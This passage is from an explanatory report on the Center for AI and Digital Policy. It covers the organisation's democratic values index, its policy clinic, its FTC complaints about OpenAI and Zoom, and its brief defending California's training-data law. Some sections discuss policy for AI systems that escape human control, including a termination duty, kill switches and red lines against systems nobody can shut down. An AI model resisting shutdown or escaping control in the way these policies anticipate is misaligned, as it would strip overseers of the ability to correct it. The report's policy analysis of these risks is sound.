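The treaty metric should change few results on its own. It is worth one point in 12, so it can move a country to another tier only if the country is already close to a tier boundary. CAIDP could show how much the metric matters by publishing the tiers with and without it.

### Who uses the index

Much of the published praise for the index comes from people who know the subject but are not independent judges, because they have ties to the project. CAIDP printed endorsements from Wonki Min and Oreste Pollicino with the edition published in 2023, and both had been on the research team for the first edition. Pam Dixon had also been on that team, and her organisation, the World Privacy Forum, welcomed the second edition in *WPF commends CAIDP's AI and Democratic Values Index*. Alain Berset, the secretary general of the Council of Europe, has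 called the index a "trusted global reference". CAIDP gave him an award at the launch of the 2026 edition, according to its *Ai and Democratic Values Roundtable* (2026).

Searches found no scholarly study that tests the scores, but the index does get passing mentions. For example, *AI Amplified Democratic Backsliding an Exploration*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, lists it as related work beside a Freedom House report.

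The clearest sign of government interest comes from South Korea. In February 2022 its science ministry publicised the country's rise to the top tier, and the minister, Lim Hye-sook, promised to "continue to promote" the ethical development of AI, which was already government policy. Searches found no government that had changed a law or practice because of its score, though a government that advertises a good grade may care about keeping it, which would give CAIDP some influence.

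The country reports may be more useful than the rankings. Justin Longo of the University of Regina, in an endorsement that CAIDP published, singled them out as a valuable collection of case studies. A civil servant who wants to know how other countries oversee AI can follow the footnotes to the original laws without accepting CAIDP's view of which country did best. Clinic participants can also show a report to employers, but each report is written by a team and often builds on the work of earlier classes, so an employer judging one person's research would need to ask which parts were theirs.

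## Policy comments, legal filings and what CAIDP campaigns for

Newcomers to the clinic learn to find opportunities for public comment, while members of the Policy Group and the Legal Group contribute to CAIDP's submissions. The two groups meet for half an hour each Monday, and CAIDP expects their members to work about eight hours a week, according to CAIDP's *AI Policy Clinics*.

CAIDP lists 17 statements between late February and early October 2025, sent to recipients including the government of Lesotho, India's information technology ministry, the Dutch data protection authority and committees of the US Congress. It credits one, on privacy-enhancing technologies, to the Policy Group's OECD team. A small organisation that issues more than two statements a month can hardly do new research for each, so many probably apply positions it already holds.

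### A comment on California's rules for automated decisions

One of the 17 went to the California Privacy Protection Agency, which was extending the state's consumer privacy law to software that makes or helps to make decisions about people. The agency had revised its draft once after hearing from the public, and on 9 May 2025 it asked for comments on the new version. CAIDP filed *Regulation of Automated Decisionmaking* on 2 June.

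CAIDP had raised concerns about these systems a year earlier, in a statement to the California Assembly on a different bill. It said that AI used in "employment, housing, and lending" can produce "unaccountable, opaque and often unfair results", according to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*.

The agency's revisions had gone the other way, although they suggest that comments can change a regulation. TechFreedom (2025), a Washington think tank that usually favours light regulation of technology, had asked for a narrower definition of the software covered and later commended the agency for amending the draft in response to comments. Labour and civil-society groups complained that the agency had substantially weakened the rules.

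In September 2025 the agency announced that the state's Office of Administrative Law had approved the final rules, according to PYMNTS's *California Gives Final Approval to New Regs* (2025). California now regulates these systems, but the approval doesn't show that CAIDP's comment changed the rules. When many groups comment on the same draft, it is hard to credit any one of them with the result.

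### The Universal Guidelines for AI

Promoting the Universal Guidelines comes first among the goals in CAIDP's *About the Center for AI and Digital Policy*. The Public Voice, a coalition that EPIC had set up, published them in Brussels in October 2018. There are 12:

- Two are rights. People may learn the basis of an AI decision that concerns them, including the factors and logic behind it, and may have a person make the final decision.
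- Seven are duties for institutions that use AI. They must make known who is responsible for a system; prevent unfair bias and unlawful discrimination; assess a system's purpose, benefits and risks before deploying it, and answer for its decisions; ensure that it is accurate, reliable and valid; establish where its data came from and whether the data are good enough; assess the safety risks of systems that control physical devices; and secure systems against cyberattack.
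- Two are prohibitions, on secret profiling by any institution and on general-purpose scores that a national government gives its citizens or residents.
- The last is a duty to terminate a system if human control of it is no longer possible.

The termination duty follows from the others, because an institution that has lost control of a system cannot correct the system's biased decisions or let a person overrule them. But by the time human control is impossible, switching the system off may be impossible too. The one-sentence guideline does not define loss of control or require developers to show in advance that they can stop their systems. A law would have to do both to make the duty work.

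### Treaties, bans and state laws

CAIDP wants governments to ban facial surveillance and other forms of mass biometric identification. It bases this position on its early work on the index, which found that facial surveillance was the most controversial use of AI and the one most closely associated with the denial of fundamental rights. The EU's AI Act restricts police use of live facial recognition in public places but allows exceptions, for example in searches for missing people. Those exceptions are the best argument against a complete ban, and the usual reply is that the cameras must scan everyone to find one person.

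CAIDP also campaigns for governments to sign and ratify the AI Treaty, and for the UN Human Rights Council to appoint a special rapporteur, an independent expert who would report on AI and human rights. CAIDP values the treaty because it is binding, but it takes effect only after five ratifications, at least three by members of the Council of Europe. It also exempts national security and gives each country some choice over how to deal with private companies, so a government could ratify it without changing much.

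CAIDP gives less attention to liability, meaning who pays when an AI system causes harm. No title on its list of statements mentions it. The Universal Guidelines make institutions responsible for their systems' decisions, and *In the Matter of OpenAI* (2023), CAIDP's complaint about GPT-4, objects that the company "already disclaims liability" for the consequences. This principle of responsibility leaves open questions that a liability law has to settle, such as whether a victim must prove negligence and how to divide the blame between a model's developer and the business using it.

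In the United States, CAIDP defends the right of states to make their own AI laws. In May 2025, Republicans in the House of Representatives proposed to stop states from enforcing such laws for ten years. On 13 May, CAIDP wrote to the National Association of Attorneys General to oppose preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. Three days later, 40 attorneys general asked Congress to reject the proposal, and in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. CAIDP's letter probably had little influence on the attorneys general, because 40 officials would normally need more than three days to agree on a letter of their own.

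Companies that favour preemption object to following different rules in each state. CAIDP thinks good rules can start in the states. It says that if California's law on training data survives in court, other jurisdictions may adopt similar laws.

### The complaints about OpenAI and Zoom

CAIDP's best-known legal action is the complaint about OpenAI that it filed with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) on 30 March 2023. The FTC enforces US law against unfair and deceptive business practices. Anyone can send it a complaint, and it decides whether to act.

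In the complaint, CAIDP called GPT-4 "biased, deceptive, and a risk to privacy and public safety". The FTC had said that the use of AI should be transparent, explainable, fair and empirically sound, and CAIDP argued that GPT-4 met none of these standards. It asked the FTC to investigate, halt further commercial releases and make sure safeguards were in place. Fortune (2023) noted that the filing came a day after a much-publicised open letter calling for a six-month moratorium on developing next-generation AI models.

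CAIDP (2023) points out that in settlements in 2021 and 2022, the FTC made two companies delete algorithms built on improperly obtained data. These settlements gave CAIDP some precedent for requesting tough action, but stopping a company from releasing new products would have gone much further.

According to CAIDP, the FTC did not acknowledge the complaint at first. CAIDP added new evidence on 10 July, and days later the press reported that the agency was investigating OpenAI. *ChatGPT maker OpenAI probed by FTC* (Hamilton, 2023) reported that the FTC was examining whether the company had broken consumer protection law by scraping public data and publishing false information.

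CAIDP calls the FTC's inquiry "the investigation CAIDP requested" and says that the FTC's questions closely followed its complaint. The complaint may well have helped prompt the inquiry, but the FTC had other reasons to ask the same questions. ChatGPT's errors and its use of personal data were already in the news, and regulators abroad were acting on them.

The FTC did not issue the order CAIDP wanted. In November 2023, CAIDP sent a 37-page supplement urging the FTC to complete its investigation, but OpenAI kept releasing new models. It is unclear how the investigation ended.

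The FTC is investigating OpenAI again. It opened a new inquiry into AI companies in the summer of 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026), which relays reports by CBS News and ABC News. In October the agency subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over safety incidents, Curi reported for Axios in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (2026). Each subpoena runs to more than 50 pages and covers security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026), which relays Axios's reporting. CAIDP raised much the same concerns in 2023, but there is no sign that its complaint led to the new inquiry.

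CAIDP filed another complaint with the FTC on 31 August 2023, about Zoom's use of machine learning and AI. Earlier that month, customers had protested against terms of service that seemed to let the video-call company train AI on their calls, and Zoom had changed the terms. CAIDP lists the complaint on its home page with a letter and a press release, but doesn't report a result there.

### The California training-data case

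The most recent filing supports California's AB 2013, which CAIDP had backed as a bill in 2024. The law requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. The summary must cover 12 topics, including where the data came from, whether the data contain personal information or copyrighted material, and whether the developer cleaned or processed them. The requirement took effect on 1 January 2026.

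Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued three days before that, arguing that the law compels it to speak, takes its trade secrets and is too vague. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block the law while the case proceeds, because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, arguing that the only interest California had asserted was "consumer curiosity", according to MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026).

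On 21 July 2026, CAIDP filed an amicus brief urging a US appeals court to uphold California's AI transparency law. It filed the brief with prominent AI researchers and the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which Stuart Russell leads. They argue that nobody can meaningfully assess a generative model without basic information about its training data, according to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026). Undisclosed data can hide personal information, illegal material or benchmark contamination, in which a model has already seen the questions later used to test it and so appears more capable than it is.

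While preparing the brief, CAIDP also planned to cite the danger of AI being misused for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. CAIDP says removing certain material from the training data is "probably the best safeguard" against such misuse, and without transparency outsiders cannot tell whether a developer has removed it.

The law requires only a high-level summary, which gives this argument limited support. OpenAI's summary groups its data into broad sources such as public material, partnerships and users, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). A developer might mention that it had filtered out dangerous material, but nobody could check this from the summary. The law's defenders face a trade-off, because requiring less detail weakens xAI's claim about trade secrets but also makes the law less useful for safety.

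The Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November 2026. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not ruled by 28 November, and developers must still publish their summaries. Its ruling will decide only whether xAI gets temporary relief, so the constitutional questions could stay open for some time.

### Where human rights meet catastrophic risk

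CAIDP has taken up both the harms that AI is already doing and the risk of catastrophe, although people who work on AI and human rights have often been wary of warnings about catastrophe, which they fear will draw attention from existing harms. In a public letter of March 2023 announcing the OpenAI complaint, Hickok and Rotenberg called for laws against algorithmic bias and also warned of "catastrophic outcomes". They wanted society to assert control over AI "before we lose control".

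CAIDP's choice of board members and award winners is consistent with this. Russell, a member of its board, has argued for years that advanced AI could escape human control. In April 2026 CAIDP gave one of its AI Policy Leader awards to Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who has become a prominent voice on catastrophic risk. At the same ceremony it gave another award to Sam Gregory of Witness, a group that helps people use video to defend human rights.

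Red lines appeal to both camps. In September 2025, scientists and public figures including Russell and Bengio issued the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which asks governments to agree on international bans by the end of 2026. The campaign's examples include mass surveillance, a standard concern of rights groups, and systems that nobody can shut down once human control is lost. Banning such systems would make the termination duty in the Universal Guidelines a condition for building a system. CAIDP listed an event on AI red lines at the University of California, Berkeley, in October 2025.

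The two concerns can still call for different rules. Most of the Universal Guidelines apply once an institution uses a system to make decisions about people. Someone worried about catastrophe may want to stop a model during training, before it makes any such decisions.

This difference became important in September 2026, when a debate about slowing the development of the most advanced AI dominated US technology policy, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to slow down, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. AI executives signed a safety accord with President Trump, while Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two safety bills. Florida asked a court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards.

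A news search found no statement by CAIDP on any of this. The best guide is its position in 2023, when it wanted a regulator to stop one company's commercial releases until safeguards existed. That was narrower than a halt to development. CAIDP prefers binding law, so it would probably find a voluntary accord inadequate. Florida's demand is closer to what CAIDP asked for, though it covers development as well as release.

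### The case against CAIDP's approach

The usual objection to such rules is that they delay useful technology. The most persistent recent advocate of this view is the Center for Data Innovation. It is part of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank whose funders have included large technology companies. The center's articles oppose policies like CAIDP's but do not criticize CAIDP by name. In the center's *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI* (2026), Daniel Castro contrasts politicians who want to constrain the pace of AI with those who want to speed up its adoption and ensure it brings tangible benefits. He had already argued for making AI safer without a slowdown in the center's *The Case for Safer AI Without Slowing Progress* (2026).

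A colleague, David Kertai, argues against something close to the termination duty in the Center for Data Innovation's *AI Kill Switches Won’t Solve the Rogue AI Problem* (2026). He opposes making companies maintain the means to shut down AI services whenever the government orders it. The Universal Guidelines leave the decision to the institution running the system, which avoids the worry that officials might abuse such a power. But they rely on a company to switch off its own product, perhaps at great cost to itself.

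In the March 2023 letter, CAIDP answers the charge of obstruction by saying, "We favor growth and innovation." It says that AI may bring a wide range of benefits but that people must keep control of it to manage the risks, and it describes the proposed pause as time for institutions and laws to catch up. This is a reasonable aim, but CAIDP did not estimate how much a pause would harm people already using the product, and it described the safeguards that would end the pause only in general terms. The charge of obstruction is weaker against CAIDP's transparency proposals. By CAIDP's account, OpenAI and Anthropic were already working to comply with California's law, which suggests that the burden is bearable.

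An applicant may also worry that a course run by an advocacy group will teach only one side. The syllabus is mixed evidence on this. Most of the texts it covers, such as the OECD Principles and the UN resolution, are mainstream. Participants also study how individual countries govern AI, which should introduce them to approaches that CAIDP dislikes.

Nearly all the listed texts call for more governance of AI, and none sets out the case for less. A note to 2026 participants on the clinic's page lists CAIDP's priorities for the year, which include enforcing the EU AI Act and getting the AI Treaty ratified. The 11 graduation speakers to date include officials from UNESCO, the Council of Europe and the European Commission, and the head of the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, which donates to CAIDP. The speakers disagree about some things, and one of them, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind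 Narayanan, is well known for doubting claims that AI will soon become uncontrollable. None of the 11 is known mainly for opposing AI regulation.

When CAIDP invited suggestions for the OpenAI complaint, it said that it makes evidence-based arguments, cites published work and could not use "unsupported claims". That standard is worth learning, but a brief can meet it while citing only the evidence that helps its side. Applicants could ask CAIDP whether any week of the course assigns a serious argument against the EU AI Act or the treaty. If none does, they can find one in Castro's articles or TechFreedom's filings.
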